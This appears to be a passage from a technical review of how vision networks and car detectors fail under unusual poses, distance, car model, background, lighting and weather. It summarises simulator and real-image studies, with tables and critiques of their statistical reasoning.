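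Ollikka and colleagues compared networks with people on 51 objects rendered without a background. Each network or person chose between the correct label and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
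| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last three are vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words. The rotated images were harder than a random selection, because another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified nearly half of them. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80 per cent, still far below people's accuracy. When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, about the length of one video frame, their accuracy on rotated objects fell almost to the classifiers' level. But the classifiers more often went wrong over misleading details, such as stretcher legs that look like matchsticks, while people more often went wrong when an object's overall shape was ambiguous.

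Gemini's score shows that networks can overcome this weakness, at least when choosing between two labels for a single object. Other models from the same period did less well on a different test. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut an object out of a photograph, reconstructed it in three dimensions, rotated, moved or resized it, and used an image generator to blend it back in. GPT-4o correctly answered 75.4 per cent of questions about the original photographs, 56.3 per cent after random changes and 50.3 per cent after a search for difficult changes.

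Some of that loss may come from distortions in the altered pictures rather than from the poses. Ruan and colleagues tried to limit distortion by training a second network to score how natural each image looks. Even so, in a test on ImageNet photographs, the images produced by the search scored only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism. The researchers also reproduced the difficult poses with 12 physical objects. OpenCLIP, a network that matches images to text, had recognised all of the objects in their ordinary positions. In the difficult poses, it recognised none of the computer-made versions but 51.3 per cent of the video frames of the real objects, so pose accounted for only about half of the loss.

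The best networks for naming single objects no longer show the collapse in accuracy that Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018. Many networks from 2022 to 2024 still lost accuracy on rotated objects, but at least one nearly matched people. Newer vision-language models have since replaced all of those in the table and may do better. The answer is less certain for car detectors. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the YOLOv3 test on a detector from 2025 or 2026, and a good score at choosing between two labels does not show that a detector would put a box around an overturned lorry 60 metres away.

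### Poses that occur on a road

An obvious objection to *Strike (with) a Pose* is that most of its poses never occur in traffic. When pitch and roll are each drawn from the full circle, the chance that both fall within 10 degrees of zero is (20/360)², or 1 in 324. Turning a vehicle by 180 degrees in both pitch and roll also leaves it upright, so vehicles are upright in 2 of every 324 poses, about 0.6 per cent. A network that recognised every upright vehicle and nothing else would therefore score about 0.6 per cent on this test. Vehicles on their roofs make up another 0.6 per cent, and vehicles on either side 1.2 per cent. In the remaining 97.5 per cent, the vehicle is standing on end or tilted at an angle it could not hold on level ground.

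The objection doesn't apply to all of the unusual poses, however. Some do occur, and they differ in difficulty:

- **Sideways cars** are upright and differ from ordinary traffic only in yaw. YOLOv3 labelled the five large vehicles in the table correctly in 99 per cent of upright views from all around, so orientation alone should cause few failures here.
- **Steep ramps** add pitch. A gradient of 15 per cent tilts a car by 8.5 degrees relative to a camera on level ground, which is within the range that the newer classifiers handled well.
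- **Towed cars** can tilt slightly more. Lifting the front wheels by half a metre on a car with 2.6 metres between its axles gives 11 degrees. The tow truck in front may cause more trouble than the angle, because the two vehicles overlap.
- **Overturned vehicles** are the serious case. A vehicle on its side has rolled by 90 degrees, the angle at which Abbas and Deny found the lowest accuracy, though their figure combines rotations about different axes.

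An overturned lorry can also show a following driver only its roof or underside. The driver can't see its tail lights or number plate, and its wheels may be pointing away. Its bounding box is still an ordinary size. At 60 metres, the silver hatchback lying on its side across the lane would be about 45 pixels wide and 19 high, larger than the same car seen from behind. If a detector misses the hatchback, a lack of pixels is unlikely to be the reason.

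Fixed cameras have recorded real overturned vehicles. *Enhancing Highway Safety* (2025) describes 48,144 labelled camera and lidar frames from roadside sensors on the German A9 motorway, including accidents in which vehicles overturned or caught fire. *TAD* (2022), a collection of surveillance videos, also includes rollovers, and *Big Data and Deep Learning in Smart Cities* (2024) has separate classes for rear-end and head-on collisions that end in a rollover. These collections show that such poses occur and what damaged vehicles look like. They don't show how often a driver encounters an overturned vehicle, because their makers deliberately selected accidents. The fixed cameras also film the road from a different position than a car's camera.

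Unusual views can have severe consequences in automated driving even when the vehicle is upright. Alcorn and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. The truck had not overturned, and the lighting as well as the angle may have contributed, so the crash isn't direct evidence that networks fail on rotated vehicles.

### What a plausible sample does to the failure rate

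A detector's overall failure rate depends on how the tester samples poses. In a made-up example, a detector fails on 2 per cent of upright vehicles, 60 per cent of vehicles on their side or roof, and 98 per cent of the rest. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2 to 98 per cent, depending on how many vehicles of each kind are in the test.

| Sample | Upright | On side or roof | Other poses | Failure rate |
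|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotations | 0.6% | 1.9% | 97.5% | 97% |
| Traffic with one overturned vehicle in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Accident scenes, half of the vehicles overturned | 50% | 50% | 0% | 31% |

In the traffic sample, overturned vehicles add only 0.006 percentage points to the average failure rate, too little to notice. But an overturned vehicle is usually stationary and often blocks a lane, so missing one is much more dangerous than the average miss. Testers should therefore report the failure rate for each type of pose separately.

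The tester can sample only plausible poses by first choosing whether the vehicle is upright, on its side or on its roof, and then drawing the yaw from the full circle. Small random tilts should follow the slope of the ground. Alternatively, the tester can drop the vehicle from a low height at a random angle in a physics simulator and let it settle. This excludes cars balanced on a bumper and produces poses the tester might not have listed, such as a van leaning against a crash barrier.

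The tester should also check the 3D models. Artists who build cars for games and simulators have little reason to model the underside in detail, so an overturned car may expose a flat, untextured surface that no real car has. Hamdi and colleagues' two car models show how much such differences can matter. An intact lorry on its side is also unusual, since a real one is likely to have broken windows, bent panels and perhaps its load spread over the road. The tester should render the same damaged model upright before attributing a failure to the pose.

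## How is a failure traced to distance, viewing angle, car model or background?

A single failed image doesn't show why the detector failed, because the car's colour, its distance or the background could be responsible. To find the cause in the image where SqueezeDet reported one car as three, Fremont and colleagues changed some features of the scene and kept the rest the same.

### One car reported as three

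The network had been trained on 4,000 game images with one to four cars each. The failed image showed a single car from behind at a slight angle. On that image, the network had 100 per cent recall and 33.3 per cent precision. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine scenarios that each kept part of the original scene and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each.

| Scenario | What varied | Precision | Recall |
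|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |
| 2 | Background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | Small changes in position and heading | 62.8% | 100% |
| 4 | Position, but always close | 53.1% | 99.3% |
| 5 | Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% | 98.6% |
| 6 | Position and angle | 67.5% | 100% |
| 7 | Background, model and colour | 61.3% | 100% |
| 8 | Position, but always close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% | 100% |
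| 9 | Position and model, but always close | 58.6% | 100% |

The apparent angle is the angle from which the camera sees the car. To vary the background, the program moved the camera and the car together to another part of the map, so the car stayed in the same place in the picture.

The network missed at most two of the 150 cars in any scenario, so nearly all its errors were extra boxes. One extra box in an image halves the precision, so the 50.5 per cent precision in scenario 2 means the network still drew about one extra box per image wherever the car stood.

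Fremont and colleagues then compared pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect.

| Feature tested | Scenarios | Precision with the feature fixed | Precision with it varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and colour | 2 and 7 | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| Apparent angle | 5 and 6 | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| Closeness | 8 and 5 | 52.4% | 58.9% |
| Model, among close cars | 4 and 9 | 53.1% | 58.6% |

If precision rises when a feature is allowed to vary, that feature's original value contributed to the failure. The researchers concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed, but that the model mattered little when the car was close.

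### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Some of the differences are small for sets of 150 images. If the precision of individual images has a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when most values are 100, 50 or 33, the difference between two sets has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95 per cent interval of about ±6 points. The 6.5-point gap said to have "confirmed" the role of closeness is barely outside that range, and the 5.5-point gap for car model, described as small, is barely inside it, so the experiment can't really distinguish between the two. Colour complicates the comparison further, because scenario 7 varied both model and colour, while the description of scenario 9 mentions only the model.

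Their ranking of the background as the least important feature looks doubtful when four of the results are compared.

| | Original background | Varied background |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | 33.3% (one image) | 50.5% |
| Other models and colours | 80.3% | 61.3% |

Changing the background raised precision by 17 points for the original car but lowered it by 19 points for other cars, a larger difference than any that Fremont and colleagues used in their pairwise comparisons. Most cars were apparently easy to detect in the original spot, but the original car was not. A test that varies one feature at a time can't reveal such an interaction. The top-left figure also comes from an image chosen because the detector failed on it, so almost any change would probably have raised it.

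The evidence that closeness lowers precision is stronger than the published comparison suggests. Precision was 67.5 per cent when position and angle could both vary, but 53.1 per cent in scenario 4, where the car had to stay close. Fixing the angle as well lowered precision only slightly, to 52.4 per cent. If the angle could vary in scenario 4, as its description suggests, it had little effect on precision for close cars.

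A fuller test would cover all 16 combinations of four features (car, background, distance and angle), each either fixed or varied. At 150 images per combination, that makes 2,400 images, which would take two hours at three seconds an image.

### Patterns in a table of failures

A tester with hundreds of failures can instead look for what they have in common. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues stored each SqueezeDet counterexample as a row in an "error table". Some columns held the parameters the program had sampled, such as the cars' positions and the brightness. Others described the picture in everyday terms, such as the type of road, the cars' colours and whether they faced the camera.

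For numerical features, principal component analysis treats each failure as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. That direction has one value per feature, and the squares of the values add up to 1. In 500 counterexamples, the largest values were 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

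Dreossi and colleagues interpret these values in two opposite ways. When they introduce the method, they write that the detector is sensitive to features with small values, and that a large value marks a "don't care", because failures occur however the feature varies. When they report the results, they take large values as evidence that the detector is not robust to changes in those features. In a second analysis, the values were 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. They concluded that the detector was more sensitive to changes in the image than to the arrangement of the cars, even though a car's position had the largest value.

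A property that causes failures can have unusually low or unusually high variance among them, depending on the detector. Suppose the program draws a car's sideways position evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.083. If the detector fails only when the car is on the far left, the failures all have nearly the same position, and the variance is close to 0. If it fails at both edges, half the failures lie near 0 and half near 1, and the variance is about 0.25. Position causes the failures in both cases, so the analysis would have to compare the variance among failures with the variance among all scenes.

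For the descriptive columns, they counted which combinations of features occurred most often. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so they suggest limiting how many features each one includes. In their example, a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared in 13 of the 500 counterexamples. They summarised this as "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads".

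This conclusion needs a figure that the paper doesn't give, which is how often the combination occurs among all scenes. For a combination *c*,

P(failure | *c*) = P(*c* | failure) × P(failure) / P(*c*).

The combination appeared in 2.6 per cent of the failures. Uniform random sampling produced failures in 1.03 per cent of images. If the 500 counterexamples came from the same kind of sampling, the detector's failure rate on scenes with this combination depends on P(*c*), the share of all scenes that have it. If that share is 2.6 per cent, the detector fails on them no more often than usual. If it is 0.5 per cent, the detector fails on 5.4 per cent of them, which is a real weakness, though it still succeeds on about 19 in 20. It would fail on all of them only if the combination occurred in about one image in 3,700.

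The table also doesn't show that the detector missed the white car. The error could have involved one of the other cars or phantom detections.

Counts for individual car pictures are easier to interpret than counts for labels such as "white" or "forest". Uniform sampling gives each picture the same chance of being chosen, but the label counts also depend on how many white cars and forest roads are in the picture library. The three most common cars among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to their unusual designs. The table was still useful for steering later searches towards failures. To use it to explain failures, the tester should also store the scenes in which the detector succeeded, which the program has already rendered.

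### Rules that separate failures from successes

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, used both SqueezeDet's failures and its successes to look for short rules about the scene that predict whether the detector will be correct. They then added those rules to the Scenic program to generate new images that fit them.

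Researchers wrote four scenarios for Grand Theft Auto V and rendered 1,900 images of each, half for finding rules and half for testing them. An image counted as correct if the detector's F1 score on it, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*, was above 0.8. When a scene has only one car, the image fails if the detector misses the car or predicts an extra box.

They compared two ways of finding rules. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes at a value of one feature, such as a distance of 11 metres, until each group consists mostly of successes or mostly of failures. The anchors method starts from one scene and looks for a few of its features that are enough to predict the same result in other scenes.

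Both methods can work from the detector's results alone. Kim and colleagues also tried using the network's activations, the numbers its internal units compute for each image. They recorded which units in one layer were on or off, and found an on/off pattern that was common among images the detector got right. They then split those images by whether they had the pattern, and looked for rules, still based on scene features, that predicted each group. They hoped that the detector was right for the same reason on images that shared the pattern, which would make the relevant features easier to find.

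In one scenario, a car sticks out over a striped traffic island 5 to 20 metres from the camera. SqueezeDet was correct on 65.3 per cent of these images. The best rule for success limited the car's map coordinate, which put the car more than about 11 metres away. SqueezeDet was correct on 89.4 per cent of the test images that met this rule. The best rule for failure required the car to be a Pranger (one of the game's 14 vehicle models), within 8.84 metres of the camera and beyond a certain map coordinate. When Kim and colleagues generated 500 new images with this rule, the failure rate rose from 34.7 to 87.2 per cent.

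The activations helped with only one of these rules, raising the best result from 84.3 to 89.4 per cent. In the other three scenarios, they added only about one point. The failure rule came from the detector's results alone, and the best failure rule found with activations reached 73.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between activation patterns and failures.

A rule can pick out scenes with a high failure rate and still explain only a minority of failures. If the program picks the 14 models equally often, only about 7 per cent of scenes contain a Pranger, so the rule can account for at most 18 per cent of the failures in this scenario. In another scenario, the failure rule specified the models of three cars and the ranges of three colour values. Applying the rule raised the failure rate from 10.4 to 57.3 per cent. With even sampling, about one scene in 180,000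 would meet those conditions, so a tester could run the original program for days without seeing one.

The camera also stayed in one place throughout each scenario, so a closer car appeared against a different part of the background and in a different part of the picture. The rule shows where failures were common, but closeness may be only part of the reason. The rule does agree with the results of Fremont and colleagues, whose scenarios moved the camera around the map.

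### Car type, colour and background with newer detectors

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, tested ten newer models. Eight were detectors, including a Faster R-CNN and models from the YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR families. The other two outline objects pixel by pixel, and the researchers drew boxes around the outlines.

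The BEV2EGO method starts from an overhead plan of a road with two cars and calculates where each car appears in the camera's view and from which side it is seen. One image generator produces a picture of each car from that side, and another generates the road and surroundings. The study used 1,200 scenes, with nine versions of each, so that a chance feature of one generated background would not decide the result.

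For each car, the test used the detector's highest confidence in the class "car" among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The score is 100 per cent minus the median of this confidence over the nine versions, so lower is better. Faster R-CNN scored 11.2, the larger YOLOv5x6 31.5 and the small YOLOv5n 49.5. YOLOv5x6 had the highest average precision of the three on ordinary photographs. The score reflects low confidence as well as missed cars, so a detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.7 scores 30.

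The table shows how much the score, averaged over all ten models, changed with the car's colour and with the background.

| Car type | Best to worst of 11 colours | Best to worst of 6 backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 19.1 to 27.0 | 17.9 to 27.8 |
| Saloon | 18.0 to 38.1 | 21.7 to 30.8 |
| Sports car | 26.1 to 39.8 | 28.8 to 31.9 |
| Smart car | 21.8 to 33.8 | 27.2 to 31.0 |
| SUV | 18.1 to 28.9 | 19.5 to 25.9 |

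Colour seems to matter more than background for every type except the coupe. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because there are more colours than backgrounds and so fewer cars per colour than per background, with only about 44 of each type in each colour.

No colour was difficult on every type of car. Black sports cars had the worst score in the experiment, 39.8, but black SUVs scored 21.8, which is about average for an SUV. A tester who looked only at colour would miss this difference. In one scene near a lake, Faster R-CNN labelled a partly hidden black sports car as a boat. When the researchers changed only the car's colour, the detector recognised the car with high confidence. They also varied the cars' positions, but published no results by distance.

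In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) found a similar interaction between size and background. Their software renders an object under any combination of conditions and records the results. They used it to test ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 16 mostly household objects. The classifier usually recognised an orange magnified to twice its size, but not against one sunlit mountain background. Testing magnification and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

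For each point on an object's surface, the software can calculate the classifier's accuracy on the images in which that point is visible. Accuracy for a coffee mug was lower when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on seeing coffee inside, since mugs in its training photographs usually contained some. To test this, they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same label for every mixture in only 20.7 per cent of the views, and it was most likely to choose "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee.

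The same procedure would work for a car detector. If recall is low whenever a car's left tail light is hidden, the tester can remove the light from the 3D model without changing the viewing angle. If recall stays high after the light is removed, the angle is a more likely cause than the missing light.

### Why distant cars fail

The silver hatchback is 38 pixels wide at 30 metres, 12 pixels at 100 metres and less than 5 at 250 metres. At that size, the wheels, windows and lights merge into a few patches of colour.

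*TruckDrive* (2026), a collection of real motorway images for testing automated lorries, shows that detection results fall sharply with distance. The researchers trained four detectors on these images and measured mean average precision, averaged over nine kinds of object and IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 41.2% | 24.7% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
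| ViTDet | 58.3% | 51.8% | 33.9% | 3.3% |
| YOLO11x | 36.3% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| DINO | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 15.3% |

A shortage of distant examples is unlikely to explain the decline, because the collection has similar numbers of objects at all distances. The pass rule explains some of it, since a small shift lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. A box 10 pixels wide that is one pixel too far to the side has an IoU of 0.82 and fails at the 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 thresholds, even though the detector found the object.

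Resolution is easier to test in a simulator. Chaar and colleagues trained a detector on CARLA images from eight maps and found that accuracy fell as they extended the range from 50 to 200 metres. Larger input images helped, especially with distant objects, which supports the idea that detection fails on distant cars because they cover too few pixels. But the detector found traffic lights reliably even though they are small, so pixel count isn't the only factor. Their distinctive pattern is still recognisable at low resolution, whereas a distant car may look like any other dark rectangle.

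*Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to give distant objects more pixels. It first locates the distant objects in a small copy of the image. It then warps the full-resolution image, enlarging that area and shrinking the rest, before detecting objects. Beyond 250 metres, its mean average precision was 0.326, compared with 0.185 for the best existing detector.

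Most of the improvement, however, came from a change in training rather than from the warp. Their basic network scored 0.17 beyond 250 metres. Training it to restore slightly displaced copies of the correct boxes raised that to 0.29. Adding the warp raised the score to 0.33, while the score within 50 metres fell from 0.69 to 0.61. The basic network was therefore failing to use some of the information in those few pixels.

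The distances in this experiment are estimates, because lidar and radar are unreliable that far away. Ewen and colleagues calculated them from the height of each box as

*d* = *fH*/*h*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *H* the average height of that kind of object and *h* the height of the box. If the average car is 1.6 metres high, the 1.5-metre hatchback at 240 metres counts as being 256 metres away. A car whose lower half is hidden may seem twice as far away as it is. The bands therefore sort objects by apparent size as much as by distance.

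In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues plotted their results on the road photograph, with a marker at each car position. The marker's colour showed the detector's confidence and its size showed the IoU. The early YOLO's results got worse with distance, as expected when a car covers fewer pixels. Distance doesn't explain SqueezeDet's blind spot on the right, which may come from the single background photograph. To check, a tester could mirror the background and rerun the search. The background would be the cause if the blind spot moved to the left, but if it stayed on the right, the network would be treating the two sides of the image differently.

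### Why very close cars can fail too

Fremont et al. and Kim et al. both found that SqueezeDet did worse with close cars, even though a close car has plenty of pixels. In the variants of the one-car image, the network almost always found the car but also drew extra boxes.

The way SqueezeDet proposes boxes may explain this. At 30 metres, the hatchback spans about two of the network's grid points across. At 5 metres, it is 230 pixels wide and spans more than a dozen, each of which can propose nine boxes. Some of those grid points receive mainly a wheel arch, a door or half of the rear window, which the network may detect as a smaller car.

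Non-maximum suppression doesn't always remove such boxes. When a small box lies entirely inside a large one, their IoU is the small box's area divided by the large box's area. A box around the left third of the car therefore has an IoU of 0.33 with the box around the whole car, below SqueezeDet's usual threshold of 0.4, so both remain. Another box around the right third would also remain, making three detections of one car. The published results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The boxes from the original failure would show whether the extra ones lay inside the car or beside it.

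The network may also have seen too few close cars in training. On a straight road, a fifth of the positions within 50 metres are less than 10 metres away, compared with a twenty-fifth in a large open space, where there is more room farther out. Fremont and colleagues placed their training cars at random on the visible road, so their share of close cars was probably between these. They blamed the failure on a gap in the training set and later added close cars to it.

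A car's size in the image normally changes with its distance from the camera, but a tester can separate the two by changing the focal length. A hatchback 6 metres away is 192 pixels wide at a focal length of 640 pixels, and so is one 12 metres away at 1,280 pixels. If the extra boxes remain when the camera moves back and zooms in, the car's size in the image is the likely cause. If they disappear, the steep perspective of a close view may be responsible. Zooming in also shows less of the background, so the tester should repeat the comparison in several places on the map.

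## What do darkness, low sun, rain and fog do to detection?

A change in light or weather can make a detector miss a car it had detected before, even if the car hasn't moved. Fremont and colleagues tested this in Grand Theft Auto V with the SqueezeDet model that had reported one car as three. They kept their general scenarios but fixed the time and weather at noon in sunshine for one test set and midnight in rain for another.

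| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Default mix of times and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the detector drew many more wrong boxes but missed hardly any more cars. If the percentages are totals over all cars, it drew about 16 wrong boxes per 100 cars at noon and 35 at midnight. A car whose box is misplaced also counts as missed, and the detector missed only about 7 cars in 100 at midnight, so at least 27 of the 35 wrong boxes must have been duplicates or boxes where there was no car. Headlights reflected in wet tarmac could produce such boxes, but the published figures don't show where the wrong boxes were.

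Time and weather changed together, so the test can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. Two more test sets, one of rain at noon and one of clear midnights, would have separated them. Another possible cause is the training images, in which rain was less common than sunshine. Fremont and colleagues suggest that these images may have included too few rainy nights.

Rain appears to add to the effect of darkness. In *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025), a detector trained on clear daytime images had an average precision for cars of 65.2 per cent on clear nights and 41.9 per cent on rainy nights. However, the two test sets contain different scenes, so rain may not explain the whole difference.

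### Building a weather sweep

A weather sweep keeps the cars, the road and the camera fixed and changes only the weather and lighting. CARLA has separate settings for cloud, falling rain, puddles, road wetness, fog, and the sun's height and compass direction. The tester might render 100 scenes at a dry, clear noon, then render them again at five or more levels of each setting, changing one setting at a time. Plotting recall, false boxes per image and the average IoU of the matched boxes against each setting shows which kinds of error grow and at what level of the setting.

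Reusing the same scenes also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the detector finds 190 of 200 cars at noon and 184 of 200 at dusk. If the two sets contain different cars, the difference of 3 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±5 points and could easily be due to chance. If they contain the same cars, the tester can see which detections changed. If six cars are lost and none gained, the probability of all six changes going the same way by chance is 2 in 64, or about 3 per cent.

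CARLA defines the sun's direction relative to the map, so the same value can put the sun in front of the camera on one street and behind it on another. The tester should therefore set the direction relative to the camera. With the camera described earlier and an image 720 pixels high, a sun straight ahead is visible when it is less than 29 degrees above the horizon.

Named conditions can also combine several changes. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) sets CARLA's fog density, on a scale of 0 to 100, to at most 0.1 for "clear" scenes but 5 to 15 for "night" scenes. Comparing the two would therefore measure the combined effect of darkness and thin fog.

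Changing one setting at a time can miss failures that occur only when two settings change together, as with a car's model and its background. The recall figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 95% | 94% |
| Low sun | 93% | 70% |

Starting from a high sun and a dry road, the tester would find that a wet road alone lowers the detector's score by 1 point and a low sun alone lowers it by 2. Together they lower it by 25 points, rather than the 3 expected from adding the separate losses, perhaps because the wet road reflects the sun into the camera.

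Rendering every combination soon becomes expensive. For *RLM* (2025), a project on automotive radar, researchers combined 7 CARLA weather presets with 6 sun heights and 8 sun directions, which makes 336 settings for every scene. A pairwise design needs far fewer renders, because it only has to include every combination of any two values. For three settings with two values each, four renders are enough instead of eight:

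| Render | Sun | Road | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | High | Wet | Foggy |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Foggy |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Clear |

Any two of the last three columns contain all four possible combinations. Five settings with three levels each have 243 combinations, but 11 renders can cover every pair of levels from different settings. For 100 scenes at three seconds an image, that cuts the time from about 20 hours to 55 minutes.

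None of the four renders combines a low sun, a wet road and fog, so the design would miss a failure that needs all three. If recall drops in render 4, the cause could be the low sun, the wet road or the combination, and the tester would still have to vary them separately to find out.

### The same drives in different weather

Gaidon and colleagues ran this kind of test on their reconstructed KITTI drives, using a Fast R-CNN trained on real photographs. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) repeated the test with a Faster R-CNN on the older images and on a new version with more realistic lighting but the same shapes and movements. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, from the standard version of each drive.

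| Condition | Fast R-CNN (2016) | Faster R-CNN, older images | Faster R-CNN, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | −3.9 | −5.5 | −0.9 |
| Sunset | −6.1 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Overcast | −2.7 | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| Rain | −8.6 | −6.0 | −15.2 |
| Fog | −43.3 | −66.7 | −73.5 |

Nearly all the added errors were missed cars. Precision never fell by more than 0.9 points in these tests, so the detector drew few extra boxes that were misplaced or contained no car. The average IoU of the matched boxes fell by less than 3 points in most conditions and rose by 3 to 4 points in fog, probably because the detector was finding only the nearer cars, which are easier to box.

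The −6.0 change in recall for rain on the older images is doubtful, because tracking accuracy fell by 29.8 points in the same test. Tracking accuracy reflects missed cars, false boxes and confused identities. Precision and the number of confused identities hardly changed, so missed cars should account for almost the whole fall. Recall probably fell by closer to 30 points, in which case rain did less harm in the new images than in the older ones.

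Ordinary lighting changes also did less harm in the new images. The loss from morning light shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9 with the same cars and detector, so much of the earlier loss probably came from how the older software drew the light. Cabon and colleagues caution that the two versions create these conditions so differently that the results are hard to compare. They also tuned the tracking program separately for each version, which may have contributed to the difference.

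### Why one test finds phantoms and another finds missed cars

Bad conditions mostly led to false boxes in Grand Theft Auto V and to missed cars in the reconstructed KITTI drives. Night scenes may explain part of the difference, since none of the KITTI variants is set after dark. The confidence threshold may also contribute, because poor visibility tends to lower a detector's scores, so a high threshold produces more missed cars, while a low one lets in more false boxes.

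Gaidon and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used two tracking programs. In a related experiment, one worked best when it ignored boxes scoring below about 0.6, and the other when it ignored boxes scoring below about 0.95. In fog, the stricter program lost 53.9 points of recall and the other lost 43.3.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) describes a similar test of YOLO models that detect flying drones, using matching synthetic images of clear and bad weather. Snow and fog caused the largest increases in missed drones, while the share of false detections hardly changed. Rain had only a moderate effect. If the missed objects still receive scores just below the detection threshold, lowering it could recover some of them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether choosing a threshold for each kind of weather can recover lost recall, and how many false positives this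 adds.

### Night and fog in CARLA

Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used CARLA in *SHIFT* to test darkness separately from rain. Their data set has 2.5 million labelled frames, with varying cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic. They trained a Faster R-CNN on clear daytime images and measured its mean average precision over all object classes. It scored 46.9 per cent on clear days, 47.4 under light cloud, about 41 under heavy cloud or in rain, 37.3 at dawn and dusk, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night.

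Daytime rain lowered average precision by less than 6 points, while darkness in clear weather lowered it by more than 31. Missed cars, false detections and misplaced boxes all reduce average precision, so these scores don't show which errors increased. Sun and colleagues spread the conditions evenly over different drives instead of repeating one drive in every condition, so the traffic differs somewhat between the test sets.

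SHIFT also includes 600 sequences in which conditions change gradually, such as from day to night and back. A tester could use them to look for the light level at which a detector starts to miss cars, although the cars also move, so light is not the only thing changing. Sun and colleagues used these sequences to study a different task, assigning a class to each pixel.

### A full grid with newer detectors

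In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR in CARLA. The target was a stop sign, not a car. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction at three levels each, and ran all 243 combinations with an unobstructed view and with each of three kinds of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios.

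In each scenario, the vehicle with the camera approached the sign at 30 miles an hour. To pass, the five networks had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the vehicle came within 25.55 metres of the sign, which is the vehicle's stopping distance on a dry road. Fog and low sun harmed detection most, and YOLOv8's confidence varied most when the two coincided.

The "low" setting put the sun 10 degrees below the horizon and the next level put it 23 degrees above, so the grid tested darkness but skipped the heights at which the sun shines almost straight into a camera. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used finer steps over a wider range.

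In the published examples, an obstruction mattered more than the weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the networks' average confidence stayed below 0.75 until the vehicle was about 13.5 metres away, even in clear daylight. In heavy rain, day or night, that distance fell to between 11 and 12.5 metres. Rain at night also made the average confidence less steady. It rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 13.5 metres and then recovered.

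The rain tests were too lenient because Vassilev and colleagues judged them by the dry-road stopping distance, even though they calculated that wet asphalt can raise the stopping distance at this speed to about 51 metres. Averaging across networks can also hide a failure, since four networks at 0.95 and one at 0 have a mean of 0.76. The test scored only confidence in the sign, so it shows delayed or missed detections but doesn't measure false detections or misplaced boxes.

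Newer results for cars come from real photographs. For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The table shows the car results for YOLO11m, the detector with the highest average precision on clear days.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
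|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 85.3% | 75.9% | 83.1% |
| Fog | 84.1% | 76.1% | 82.6% |
| Rain | 76.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| Night | 68.8% | 60.2% | 65.2% |

In rain, false boxes increased while recall barely fell, as on the rainy nights in Grand Theft Auto V. At night, both missed cars and false boxes increased. Fog made almost no difference, although it had a large effect in the simulated tests, perhaps because the real fog was thinner or the labelled cars were closer. The clear images came from a different collection than the others, so they differed in cameras and streets as well as weather.

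### How much contrast fog removes

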